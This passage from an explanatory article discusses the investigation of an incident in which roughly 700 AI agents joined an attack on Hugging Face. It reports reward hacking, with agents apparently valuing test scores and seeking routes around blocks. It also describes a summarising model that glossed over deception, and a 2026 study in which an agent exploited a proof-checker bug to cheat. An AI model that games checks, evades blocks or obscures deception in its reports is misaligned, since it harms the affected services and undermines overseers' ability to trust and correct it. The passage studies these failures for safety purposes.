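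The same problem affects the whole incident, because all these agents had the same kind of assignment. A permanent desire for high scores and a temporary desire to pass this test would have produced the same behaviour. To distinguish them, researchers would have to give the model other work, including tasks it could complete honestly and tasks that nobody scored. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run experiments like these because they had no access to the main model.

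They also didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that investigators find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. If training rewarded agents for passing tests by any means, they may have learned to value the score itself. They might equally have learned habits, such as looking for another route whenever one is blocked, without any single goal behind them.

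### How much one incident can show

For estimating how a different model would behave, the incident is closer to one observation than to 700, because nearly all of the 700 agents were copies of one model, working on similar tasks and reading one another's messages. Agents cited others' participation as a reason to join.

It also attracted attention because it was alarming. An agent that gives up on an impossible task doesn't make the news, so nobody can work out from reported incidents how often the alarming behavior occurs.

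Outsiders also depended heavily on OpenAI, which chose the dates and agreed the questions that the investigation would cover, and could remove confidential material from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access US officials get after a plane crash.

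The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and once described plainly deceptive behaviour without making the deception clear. Its summaries may therefore make the agents seem better intentioned, or better organised, than they were.

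A more controlled case had a different result. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. But several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought these agents could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in a human. Some of the few agents that considered reporting the Hugging Face attack likewise noted that they had no obvious way to report it.
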